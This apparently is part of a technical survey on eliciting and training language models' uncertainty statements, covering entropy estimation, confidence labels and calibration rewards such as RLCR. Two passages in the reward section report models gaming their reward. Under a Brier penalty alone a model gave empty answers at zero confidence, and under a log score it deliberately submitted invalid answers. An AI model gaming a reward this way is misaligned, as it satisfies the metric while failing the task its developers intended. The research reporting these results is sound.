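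$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\sum_{y_1,\dots,y_n}p(y_1)\cdots p(y_n)\,T(y_1,\dots,y_n),$$

which is a polynomial in the answer probabilities, of degree at most $n$. Entropy is not a polynomial. With two answers of probability $p$ and $1-p$, its slope grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, while the slope of a polynomial stays finite. *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (2014) draws the conclusion that entropy has no unbiased estimator from a fixed number of samples. A squared loss against a target computed from ten labels will therefore teach the model the average of that target, and for some distributions this average will differ from the entropy.

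Changing the loss function doesn't make it possible to elicit entropy directly from a fixed number of samples when there are three or more possible answers. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, if a loss function on $m$ observations elicits a single number, then the distributions that share a value of that number are the solutions of a polynomial equation of degree at most $m$. Entropy over three or more answers doesn't meet this condition for any $m$, because where one answer's probability $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, the curves of equal entropy bend in proportion to $\varepsilon\log\varepsilon$, and no polynomial equation has solutions of that shape. With only two possible answers, the model can state the probability of one of them, and we can calculate the entropy from it.

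These results concern a fixed number of labels and a model that outputs a single number. A model that outputs all $K-1$ probabilities needs only one observation under the logarithmic score. The limit also doesn't apply to surprisal, which estimates the entropy of texts, because surprisal isn't a function of the label alone. Approximate targets are also possible, but they introduce a bias that shrinks as the group grows.

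The trainer can even obtain an unbiased estimate from labels by not fixing the number of draws in advance. *Unbiased Estimators for Entropy and Class Number* (2014) gives a simple procedure. Draw one answer, then keep drawing until it comes up again. If this takes $N$ further draws, the estimate is

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{N-1},$$

or 0 if $N=1$. The sequence A, A gives 0, A, B, A gives 1, and A, B, C, A gives 1.5. To see why it works, suppose the first answer has probability $p$. The term $1/j$ appears in the sum if the next $j$ draws all miss that answer, which has probability $(1-p)^j$, so the expected sum is

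$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^j}{j}=-\log p .$$

Averaging $-\log p$ over the first answer gives the entropy. An answer with probability $p(a)$ takes $1/p(a)$ further draws on average to recur, so the average over first answers, weighted by $p(a)$, is $K$ further draws. A four-option question thus needs five responses on average, whether the distribution is $p_1$ or $p_2$. The number varies a lot, though. Under $p_1$ the first two answers usually match, but if the first answer is C, it takes 33 further draws on average to recur. For open questions with a long tail of rare answers, the average number of draws could be very high.

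The same series connects entropy to the collision probability. Keeping only the $j=1$ term and averaging over answers gives one minus the collision probability, which is well below the entropy for both $p_1$ and $p_2$. Each further term needs one more sample. *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) uses this expansion to calculate the exact bias of an estimate from a fixed number of samples.

Collision probability is the more convenient target and is easy to explain, but rare answers barely affect it. A model that splits evenly between two answers has a collision probability of 0.50. A model that gives one answer 70% of the time and spreads the rest equally over thirty others has almost the same collision probability, 0.49, but its entropy is 1.63 nats, compared with 0.69 for the even split. A trainer who wants to distinguish these cases needs entropy or another measure that is sensitive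 to rare answers.

### Larger groups or more prompts

Two samples are enough to identify the collision probability, but a single pair gives a very noisy target, since it can only be 0 or 1. A group of $n$ responses gives the share of matching pairs,

$$\hat s=\frac{\sum_a n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of responses with answer $a$. Nine As and one B, for example, give $72/90=0.80$. This estimate is unbiased for every group size from two upwards. According to *Bias Analysis in Entropy Estimation*, whole-number powers of a probability each have exactly one unbiased estimator, and the terms of $\hat s$ are the estimators for squares.

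The standard deviation of a single-pair target is 0.39 under $p_1$ and 0.44 under $p_2$. Comparing all 45 pairs among ten responses reduces it to 0.17 and 0.07. Splitting the ten responses into five separate pairs gives 0.17 and 0.19, so comparing every pair helps mainly when the spread is wide.

Top-answer frequency isn't a polynomial, and the share of the most common answer in a small group tends to overstate it. In a group of two, that share is always at least 0.5, although the true value for $p_2$ is 0.30. A larger group reduces both this error and the noise.

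With an unbiased target, a trainer can also reduce noise by using more prompts. A budget of 10,000 responses could cover 5,000 prompts twice or 1,000 prompts ten times. With two responses per prompt, each target is noisier, but the errors partly cancel because the model fits one function to all the prompts. This works only if the model can distinguish the prompts.

Casalaina-Martin and colleagues give the example of predicting the diversity of species in a region from its climate. If we observe one animal at a time, we have to learn how the frequency of every species depends on climate. A loss on pairs of animals lets us learn diversity directly, and diversity may have a simple relation to rainfall even if the frequencies of individual species don't. The spread of a model's answers may likewise be easier to predict than their full distribution.

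A simulation compared two ways of estimating variance, using data whose mean followed a wave but whose variance was always 1. One method fitted straight lines to the mean and the mean square, then combined them. The other fitted a straight line to half the squared difference between neighbouring points. Given enough data, the second method was far more accurate, because a straight line can represent the constant variance but not the wave. The simulation was designed to favour the method that uses pairs of points, so it shows that pairs can help but not how often they do.

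The simulation had to pair neighbouring points because no input appeared twice. *Multi-Observation Regression* (Frongillo, Mehta and colleagues, 2018) studies this situation and proposes four algorithms. Two have statistical guarantees, but the other two performed better in experiments. Language model trainers can avoid the problem by sampling two outputs for the same prompt.

Having more than two observations per input improves estimates of entropy. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) describes image classifiers trained with several human labels per image. The classifiers estimated the entropy of people's labels more accurately as the number of labels per image grew, with a significant gain beyond two. This fits the theory, since two labels provide information only about squares and products of two probabilities.

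### Pairs of true answers

Pairs of answers can also measure differences between prompts that a predictor misses. The last section used an even mix of $p_1$ and $p_2$ prompts that the model can't tell apart. In that mix, two answers to the same prompt match with probability 0.53, the average of the two collision probabilities, while two answers to separately chosen prompts match with probability 0.41. The gap of 0.12, which single answers can't reveal, is the variance of each answer's probability between the two kinds of prompt, summed over the four possible answers.

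*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) applies this to real-world answers instead of samples from the model. It aims to separate uncertainty due to random variation in the true answers from uncertainty due to what the model hasn't learned. The method collects two independent true answers for each input and trains the model to predict both, giving it the first answer when it predicts the second, which the paper calls cheating. Seeing the first answer doesn't improve the second prediction if the model's predictions already match the true distribution.

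Take a model that predicts heads with probability 0.5. If it knows the coin is fair, seeing one toss land heads leaves its prediction for the next toss at 0.5. If instead the coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time and the model can't tell which, one head should raise the prediction to 0.82. Johnson and colleagues turn the change into an estimate of the model's error,

$$\hat V(y\mid x)=\hat p(y\mid x)\,\big[\hat p(y\mid y,x)-\hat p(y\mid x)\big],$$

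where $\hat p(y\mid y,x)$ is the probability of a second $y$ after seeing a first. This is 0 for the fair coin and $0.5\times0.32=0.16$ for the unknown one, exactly the square of the 0.4 gap between the prediction and either true probability. They prove that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, $\hat V$ equals the average squared gap between its probabilities and the true ones.

Johnson and colleagues tested models on predicting how people label small photographs, using a dataset with more than 50 annotators per image. The best pair-trained model estimated its squared error at 0.054, and the actual error was 0.052. An ensemble of eight separately trained networks estimated 0.014, but its actual error was 0.053. They then made the task harder by scrambling part of each image and adding classes. The ensemble's error rose to 0.148 but its estimate stayed at 0.014, while the pair-trained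 model estimated 0.153 against an actual error of 0.150.

They also trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π, such as the name of a digit or whether it is even. They measured confidence as the ratio $\hat p(y\mid x)/\hat p(y\mid y,x)$, which is 1 when showing the model the answer doesn't change the probability it gives that answer. For a digit the model hadn't learned, its confidence was 0.53 in the statement that the digit is even and 0.09 in a statement that named it as "seven", close to the 0.5 and 0.1 chances of guessing correctly. Filtering by this ratio removed false statements better than filtering by log-probability or by the size of answer clusters. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and in rare cases it was above 10,000.

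The information that separates the two kinds of uncertainty comes from a second true answer to the same question, which must be independent of the first. Two samples from the language model would not provide it, because a model that answers heads half the time has a collision probability of 0.5 whether this reflects a fair coin or a lack of knowledge. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to numerical predictions and proves that entering the same measurement twice recovers only the total uncertainty, not its two parts. For most questions people ask a language model, nobody has collected two independent answers, and where only one answer is correct, a second would add nothing.

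In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) try a related idea without training on pairs. They put a candidate continuation into the prompt and measure how uncertain the model still is. They expect the model to repeat the candidate more readily when it lacks knowledge. This measure predicted better than chance whether a larger model would be confident about the same token.

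### Beliefs about an unknown distribution

*Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) studies what can be elicited, using $n$ observations, from someone who is unsure about the distribution that generates them. In its main example, a regulator asks a drug company what fraction $\theta$ of people a drug helps. The company's belief is a probability distribution over $\theta$, and the regulator pays the company based on its report and the results of $n$ independent trials. With one trial, the regulator can elicit the mean of the belief, and with two it can also elicit the variance. It cannot elicit the mode or the median with any finite number of trials.

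Similarly, suppose a model can't tell whether a prompt produces $p_1$ or $p_2$, so the probability of A, $\theta$, is either 0.90 or 0.30. If the model thinks the two equally likely, one fresh sample is enough to elicit its mean for $\theta$, 0.60, and two are enough to also elicit the variance, 0.09. Eliciting the full belief about $\theta$ generally takes infinitely many samples, but Azrieli and colleagues show that $n-1$ are enough if $\theta$ has only $n$ possible values. Here one sample is enough because $\theta$ has two possible values, and the mean is 0.60 only if the model thinks them equally likely.

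They also find that some kinds of noise do not harm elicitation. If 10% of trials return a random result, the regulator can still elicit everything it could before, although it may need a wider range of payments. The same reasoning applies to the step that decides whether two answers match. If that step answered at random 10% of the time, the measured collision probability would be $0.05+0.9s$, or 0.78 for $p_1$ and 0.28 for $p_2$, and a trainer who knew the error rate could solve for $s$. Errors at an unknown rate, or errors that are more common on some prompts than others, would still bias the target.

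The table below gives the number of observations each statistic requires per prompt, where $K$ is the number of possible answers. These numbers hold if the observations are independent and training averages over enough of them.

| Statistic | Observations per prompt | What the model states |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a given answer | 1 fresh answer | one number |
| Top-answer frequency | 1 answer | the top answer and one number |
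| Variance of numerical answers | 1 answer | two numbers |
| Variance of numerical answers | 2 answers | one number |
| Collision probability | 1 answer | $K-1$ numbers |
| Collision probability | 2 answers | one number |
| Chance that $k$ answers all agree | $k$ answers | one number |
| Entropy of answers | 1 answer | $K-1$ numbers |
| Entropy of answers, $K\geq3$ | no fixed number; $K+1$ on average if sampling continues until the first answer recurs | one number |
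| Entropy of texts | 1 text with its log-probability | one number |
| Squared error of the model's probabilities | 2 true answers | probabilities for pairs of answers |

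## What supervised fine-tuning recovers

A loss needs two sampled answers per prompt to recover the collision probability as a single number. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers themselves needs only one, because a language model already computes a probability for every text it could write. But fine-tuning recovers the distribution that the training data came from, which may be largely unrelated to the spread of the model's own answers.

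### The distribution behind the completions

Suppose a trainer draws completions for prompt $x$ from a distribution $q$. The expected loss on that prompt is the *cross-entropy* between $q$ and the model, which has two parts:

$$-\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=H(q)+\underbrace{\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}}_{D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)}.$$

Training can't change $H(q)$, the entropy of the data. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the model's distribution equals $q$ and positive otherwise, so only $q$ minimises the loss. This is the strict propriety of the logarithmic score, applied to whole texts.

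The gradient of the loss shows how a model can learn a distribution from single completions. Suppose the answer is one letter, and the model converts a logit (a raw score) $z_a$ for each letter $a$ into a probability $\pi_\theta(a)$. For a completion $y$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_a$ is $\pi_\theta(a)-\mathbb{1}\{y=a\}$. Averaged over completions drawn from the data distribution $q$, it is $\pi_\theta(a)-q(a)$. On average, training therefore raises the logit of any answer that is more common in the data than in the model's output, and stops when the two distributions match.

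If a model starts with the output distribution $p_2$ and is fine-tuned on completions sampled from $p_1$, its average loss begins at 1.23 nats and can fall to 0.43, the entropy of $p_1$. At that point the model answers A 90% of the time and has lost its original distribution. If people wrote the completions, the model learns the distribution of people's answers.

If the model's own completions are sampled at temperature 1 without filtering, training on them leaves its spread unchanged on average, because $q=\pi_\theta$. Sampling at temperature 0.7 raises the 0.90 in $p_1$ to 0.97, so training on those samples would narrow the spread. Shi and colleagues sample at 0.7 and also restrict each draw to the most probable tokens that together reach 90% of the probability, which would leave only A for a single-letter answer from $p_1$.

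The result also requires every completion to have equal weight. If the trainer divides each completion's loss by its length, the minimiser gives short completions too much probability. Suppose the data contain "1" and "10" equally often, and the model writes one digit at a time and then an end marker. The model would then learn to write "1" 60% of the time.

### One fixed completion per prompt

Many datasets contain one completion per prompt, and trainers often go through them several times. The loss for a prompt then uses the same completion every time instead of averaging over $q$, so its minimiser gives that completion a probability of 1.

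Suppose the one completion drawn from $p_2$ is A. The derivative for A is always $\pi_\theta(A)-1$, which is negative, so every pass raises A's probability. With a learning rate of 1 on the logits, the probability of A rises from 0.30 to 0.52 after one pass, 0.67 after two and 0.81 after four. If the completion had been D, the model would have moved towards certainty about D instead.

A real model shares its parameters across prompts, which slows its memorisation of the training completion for each one. If it can't fit each prompt separately, it learns how often answers occur across similar prompts, and those frequencies can preserve some of the spread in its output distribution. Repeated passes over the same completions make memorisation easier. Preserving the spread therefore requires several completions per prompt, or fresh ones on each pass.

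### Training a model to sample

Baldelli and colleagues tested how well cross-entropy training works when the trainer knows the target distribution exactly. They used 36 families of distributions, such as the Gaussian and the Poisson. They trained on 24 families, with 1,988 combinations of a family and its parameters, and held out the other 12 for testing. They ran the experiment on 12 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS series, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters.

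The experiment compared two kinds of target. A *hard target* is one number drawn from the distribution, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy on its tokens. A *soft target* specifies the whole distribution. The trainer lists the valid outputs and computes the probability each next token should have after each partial output. For a uniform choice from 1 to 10, written digit by digit, the first token should be "1" with probability 0.2, because both 1 and 10 begin with it. After "1", the model should stop or add a "0" with equal probability. The loss is the KL divergence between these probabilities and the model's, averaged over the token positions in one sampled output.

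Apart from length weighting, hard and soft targets lead to the same minimiser, because averaging the hard-target loss over many draws gives the cross-entropy with the full distribution. Hard targets are noisier, so Baldelli and colleagues drew 16 fresh completions per prompt in each of two epochs. This took 1,988 optimiser steps, compared with 189 for soft targets.

They then drew 1,000 numbers for each test prompt and measured the average gap between the sorted samples and the corresponding quantiles of the target, relative to the width of the target's middle 90%. Both methods reduced this error by a median factor of two to four. On the held-out families, the error of Qwen3-14B fell from 0.246 to 0.097 with soft targets and to 0.116 with hard ones. These families included mixtures with four peaks, although no training family had more than one peak inside its range. Adjusting the sampling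 temperature of the original models didn't achieve the same combination of accuracy and valid output, because temperature can only sharpen or flatten a model's existing distribution.

The difference in optimiser steps made it hard to tell whether the type of target mattered, so Baldelli and colleagues retrained four models on soft targets for 2,016 steps, about as many as the hard-target runs. The two methods were then statistically indistinguishable at sampling from specified distributions. Soft-target training had already reached a similar KL divergence after 189 steps, but they didn't train the hard-target models that briefly, so the experiment doesn't establish that models learn faster from soft targets.

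The training also changed answers to requests that specify no distribution. When asked for a random weekday, the original Qwen3-14B said Wednesday 80% of the time, but after training it gave its most common answer only about 40% of the time. The proportion of distinct answers to such open-ended requests rose significantly for 8 of the 12 models and fell for the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models.

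Some models lost other abilities. Averaged over the 12 models, the estimated score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 0.645 to 0.529 with soft targets and 0.551 with hard ones. GPT-OSS-20B went from solving 62 of 100 problems to two or three, while Qwen3-14B improved slightly. GPT-OSS-20B also became worse at following a format. Before training, it always produced a usable multiple-choice question when asked, but it did so only 21% of the time after soft-target training and 35% after hard-target training. Average scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense rose modestly. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may discourage models from reasoning at length, which would explain the losses in arithmetic.

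These experiments are good evidence that training on one completion at a time can teach a model a distribution. They don't test whether a model can describe its own distribution, because the trainer supplied every target and the models never stated their uncertainty.

### Training on uncertainty statements

An uncertainty statement is also text, so the same derivation applies to it. If each training example consists of a prompt, a response and an uncertainty label, training with cross-entropy fits the model to the distribution of labels that go with similar prompts and responses, rather than to the average label.

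Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of question, and the trainer labels each answer "100%" if it is right and "0%" if it is wrong. Trained with cross-entropy, the model learns to write "100%" seven times in ten, or every time if it always chooses the most probable label. If it instead output a number and were trained with squared loss, it would learn to output 70%. The trainer can also get 70% with cross-entropy by labelling each question with the share of ten sampled answers that are right. These labels have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, but "70%" is the most common, so a model that chooses the most probable label will write "70%".

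A trainer can also keep the right-or-wrong labels and read the model's probability for the label "right" instead of the word it writes. Someone who reads only the text wouldn't see this probability. For models that choose between options, *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* reports that supervised fine-tuning improved the calibration of the final decision token's probability, as expected from the derivation.

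### Labels from correctness

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state a confidence after answering arithmetic questions. They divided the questions into types, such as adding numbers with a certain number of digits, and labelled each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type, whether or not the answer was correct. They note that "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low-confidence label because GPT-3 usually failed at multiplying two-digit numbers.

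Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction questions, then tested it on other tasks. On questions with several right answers, its Brier score was 0.220, compared with 0.341 for always stating the one confidence that had worked best on the training questions. On multiplication and division, the fine-tuned model scored 0.155 and the constant confidence scored 0.153. Because Lin and colleagues always took GPT-3's most probable answer, their labels contained no information about the spread of its output distribution.

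For their method, confidence-supervised fine-tuning (CSFT), Jang and colleagues labelled each GSM8K training problem with the percentage of the model's ten sampled answers that were correct. They call these "self-consistency" labels, but their formula compares the samples with the answer key rather than with each other. If the model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, the label is 0, whereas a measure of agreement would give 100.

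The loss covers only the confidence statement, which comes after the reasoning and the answer. Each problem has one label, so the method teaches the model to state its average accuracy on the problem even if the answer it has just given is wrong. This may explain why Jang and colleagues found broadly similar calibration whether the model stated its confidence before or after its reasoning.

They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion, then tested both on GSM8K and on two datasets not used in training, MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). The last column of the table below gives the Brier score that the trained model would get if it always stated its overall accuracy on each dataset.

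| Dataset and model | Accuracy before and after | Brier score before and after | Brier score for a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama | 68.7%, 71.3% | 0.255, 0.145 | 0.204 |
| GSM8K, Qwen | 67.9%, 69.6% | 0.292, 0.229 | 0.211 |
| MATH-500, Llama | 41.2%, 56.6% | 0.480, 0.306 | 0.246 |
| MATH-500, Qwen | 55.0%, 56.4% | 0.298, 0.263 | 0.246 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama | 65.4%, 69.5% | 0.274, 0.185 | 0.212 |
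| ARC-Challenge, Qwen | 52.1%, 56.8% | 0.268, 0.258 | 0.245 |

Every Brier score improved, but only Llama's scores on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge beat the constant. The constant has an unfair advantage because setting it requires knowing the accuracy on each dataset in advance. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the improvement came from correcting general overconfidence.

Training with the real labels lowered Llama's expected calibration error on GSM8K from 0.207 to 0.057. Training with random labels lowered it to about 0.11, so roughly two-thirds of the improvement didn't require labels that matched the problems. Llama's AUROC rose from 0.51, about chance, to 0.81, which is stronger evidence that it learned something about individual problems.

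### Labels from agreement

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to state labels based on agreement, which don't require an answer key. On many questions, these labels will be similar to correctness labels. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) reports that the entropy of Qwen2.5-14B's answers to a multilingual knowledge test averaged 0.41 on questions it answered correctly and 0.98 on those it got wrong. A model trained on agreement labels would often sound less sure when it was wrong, but it would still sound confident about errors it made consistently.

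Trainers also use agreement to select training data. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, by Jang, Jang and colleagues, describes methods that train a model to prefer reasoning that leads to the majority answer. If a trainer sampled from $p_2$, kept only the responses that answered A and fine-tuned on them, the model would learn to answer A every time. This would remove the spread in its answers without teaching the model to state that spread.

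Shi and colleagues' term "response-level" describes the loss of supervised fine-tuning, but not a label that the trainer computed from a group of responses. If that label measures the spread of the responses, a model that minimizes the loss makes statements that track the spread, as far as the model can tell prompts apart. CSFT is limited because its labels measure correctness rather than spread.

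Shi and colleagues' experiments may not isolate the effect of group information, because their supervised baselines also used the group-level target. If CSFT was one of those baselines, the comparison between CSFT and their method tested two ways of using the same information. CSFT's rank correlation was slightly higher than their method's on MATH-500 but much lower on the other two datasets.

### Labels written by people or other models

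When the labels come from a person who hasn't sampled the model, cross-entropy trains a model with $p_1$ and a model with $p_2$ to make the same statements. Both models learn when that person tends to be sure.

People and models also find different things difficult. Lin and colleagues note that GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on arithmetic like 2 × 3 × 7. A model that had learned to imitate people's confidence would have been too sure of its arithmetic and perhaps not sure enough about security. Training on another model's statements of confidence has the same problem, unless the two models are uncertain about the same questions. *ConfTuner* says more broadly that fine-tuning on heuristic uncertainty estimates has limited effectiveness and doesn't generalise well.

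### Labels that go stale

Even an accurate label describes the model at the time of sampling. If the trainer measures a statistic $T$ on the original model $\pi_{\theta_0}$ and training then changes the model to $\pi_\theta$, the label is wrong by

$$T\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)-T\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

A model that has learned its labels perfectly will then describe answers it no longer gives.

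This can happen even when the loss covers only the uncertainty statement, because the same parameters also produce the answer. After CSFT, Llama's responses to GSM8K problems grew from 227 to 289 tokens on average. The model checked its own work in about 20% of them, compared with under 1.5% before. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by less than three percentage points, so correctness labels would have become only slightly too low. On MATH-500, however, labels from the original Llama model would have averaged about 41%, while the trained model was right 57% of the time.

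Agreement labels can become outdated even if accuracy doesn't change. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on Arabic raised the entropy of its answer probabilities but barely improved its accuracy. In Baldelli and colleagues' weekday example, an 80% label from before training would have been about twice the top answer's frequency afterward. Conversely, if training moved the 0.90 in $p_1$ from a wrong answer to the right one, the agreement label would still be accurate but the correctness label would be far too low.

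Shi and colleagues computed their targets from 20 responses per prompt by the base model. They then fine-tuned the model to follow an output format before training its uncertainty statements, so the targets already described an earlier version of the model when the uncertainty training began. They also appear to have evaluated every method against the same pool of sampled answers. If so, their scores wouldn't show whether the spread of the model's answers had changed.

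Lin and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping GPT-3's original answers and training it only to state its confidence in them. A developer could do the same by having the original model answer and the fine-tuned model add the confidence statement. Jang and colleagues offer a weaker safeguard, an optional KL penalty that keeps the reasoning and answer close to the original model's, but they set it to zero in their main experiments.

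The remaining option is to sample the model again during training and recompute the labels. With ten samples per problem, relabelling 1,000 problems requires 10,000 new responses. One round of relabelling may not be enough, because training on the new labels can change the model's answers again.

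## What rewards for single responses recover

Reinforcement learning reduces the problem of stale labels, because the trainer keeps sampling new responses from the current model and scores each one as it arrives. If a response includes a confidence, the score can cover that too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, start with the usual reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and subtract a Brier penalty:

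$$R=z-(q-z)^2,$$

where $q$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a confidence of 0.8, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64. If the answer is right with probability $c$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=c-\big[(q-c)^2+c(1-c)\big]=c^2-(q-c)^2.$$

For a given answer, the expected reward is highest when $q=c$, so the best confidence to state is the correctness probability. The expected reward is then $c^2$, which rises with $c$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

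The correctness term is essential. Without it, the best expected score is $-c(1-c)$, so an answer that is certain to be wrong earns the maximum score of zero. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which resulted in a perfect Brier score and zero accuracy.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score instead. If the model states confidence $q$ in its answer, the reward is $\log q$ when the answer is right and $\log(1-q)$ when it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability $c$, the expected reward is $c\log q+(1-c)\log(1-q)$. Its slope in $q$ is $c/q-(1-c)/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q=c$. A wrong answer stated with full certainty would receive a reward of negative infinity, so the method limits the penalty by treating any probability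 below 0.001 as 0.001.

This reward also has no correctness term, but Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid the collapse differently, by treating the model's generated answer as part of the prompt and training only the tokens that state the confidence.

Even with a bonus of 1 for a right answer, the logarithmic score would sometimes reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt. An honest response with probability $c$ of being right has an expected reward of $c$ minus the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome, which is negative whenever $c$ is between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns zero, so it would beat an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success. Damani and colleagues tested this with a toy task in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options, then could either predict the next draw or submit an invalid answer.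 With the logarithmic score, the model almost always submitted an invalid answer and got nothing right, while with the Brier score its accuracy was 34.4%. The logarithmic score didn't cause this failure on ordinary trivia questions, though it led to slightly lower accuracy there.

### Results of the two methods

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and finally a confidence score. They trained one model on 15,000 mathematics problems and another on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. To vary the difficulty, they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions.

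| Test questions | Training reward | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | none | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA | correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets | none | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Six other datasets | correctness only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Six other datasets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
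| Mathematics | none | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Mathematics | correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

RLCR barely lowered accuracy and greatly improved calibration. Much of the gain in Brier score came from removing general overconfidence, since a model that always stated 62.1% confidence on HotpotQA would have had a Brier score of 0.235. But the rise in AUROC shows that RLCR also taught the model to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

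Damani and colleagues trained a separate classifier to judge the correctness-only model's answers. It nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA and did better on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.78, but did worse on the six other datasets, with a Brier score of 0.27. The written analysis helped only a little. RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.09 without it, and asking the correctness-only model for one reduced its ECE only to 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence the model expresses about its reasoning.

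Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on TriviaQA to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A classifier that read the model's internal activations was about as well calibrated, but its AUROC was 0.817. The trained model, using one response, also predicted correctness better than a score based on the similarity of ten sampled answers, which had an AUROC of 0.821.

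The improvement only partly carried over to other subjects. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On common-sense questions, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64 but ECE stayed at about 0.29.

### An average over similar questions

The derivation treats correctness as a random event with probability $c$. But most training questions have one fixed right answer, so any given response is either right or wrong. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret $c$ as the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information.

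Suppose ten questions look alike to the model and it answers seven of them correctly. For each question taken alone, the reward is highest at a confidence of 1 or 0. Since the model can't tell which seven it got right, the best single number is 0.7. In general, the best confidence is

$$q^\star(s)=\Pr(\text{the answer is right}\mid s),$$

where $s$ is whatever the model can work out about the question and its answer by the time it states a confidence. If the trainer repeated the same questions often enough, the model could learn to recognise each one and state 1 or 0. That would maximise the training reward but would not help with new questions. Damani and colleagues went through their data once, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues went through TriviaQA twice.

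The average also depends on the mix of training questions. If a new dataset contains harder questions that the model cannot distinguish from the training questions, the confidence it learned will be too high. This may be why RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on the other datasets.

None of this involves the spread of the model's own answers. Let A stand for a model's most common answer to each question, and suppose the two models from the running example have these records on two groups of similar questions:

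| | Model with $p_1$ | Model with $p_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that answer A | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Share of questions where A is right | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Best confidence after answering A | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Collision probability | 0.81 | 0.26 |

RLCR would teach the model that nearly always gives the same answer to state less confidence than the model whose answers vary widely. The $p_2$ case is realistic because it resembles what Nakkiran and colleagues found when base models reasoned through grade-school problems.

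The reward expands to $2qz-q^2$, the negative of the loss that recovers the top-answer frequency. Here, however, $z$ indicates a match with the answer key rather than with a fresh sample from the model, as it does in that loss. The two objectives recover the same value only if the model's answers are distributed like the right answers to similar questions.

RLCR can also change the spread of a model's answers. Suppose that, given the information available to the model, the right answer is A, B, C or D with the probabilities in $p_2$. Answering A gets an average reward of 0.09 and the other answers get less, so the best policy is to always answer A and state a confidence of 0.30. The model's answers then have no spread, but its stated confidence correctly indicates that its answer is probably wrong.

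Damani and colleagues compared responses to the same question. They averaged the confidence for each distinct answer and added up the averages, which should total at most 1 if only one answer can be right. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on other datasets. This test checks whether the confidences are consistent with each other, but it doesn't measure how often the model gives each answer. Confidences of 0.5 in each of two answers would pass even if one answer made up 90% of the responses. RLCR draws 32 responses per prompt, so the trainer could have counted the answers, but the RLCR reward doesn't use those counts, unlike rewards that compare a group of responses with a target distribution.

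### Several answers in one response

A single confidence leaves out how the remaining probability is divided. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, have the model list $K$ different answers in one response and state a confidence for each. Their reward is

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{K}z_i-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-z_i)^2,$$

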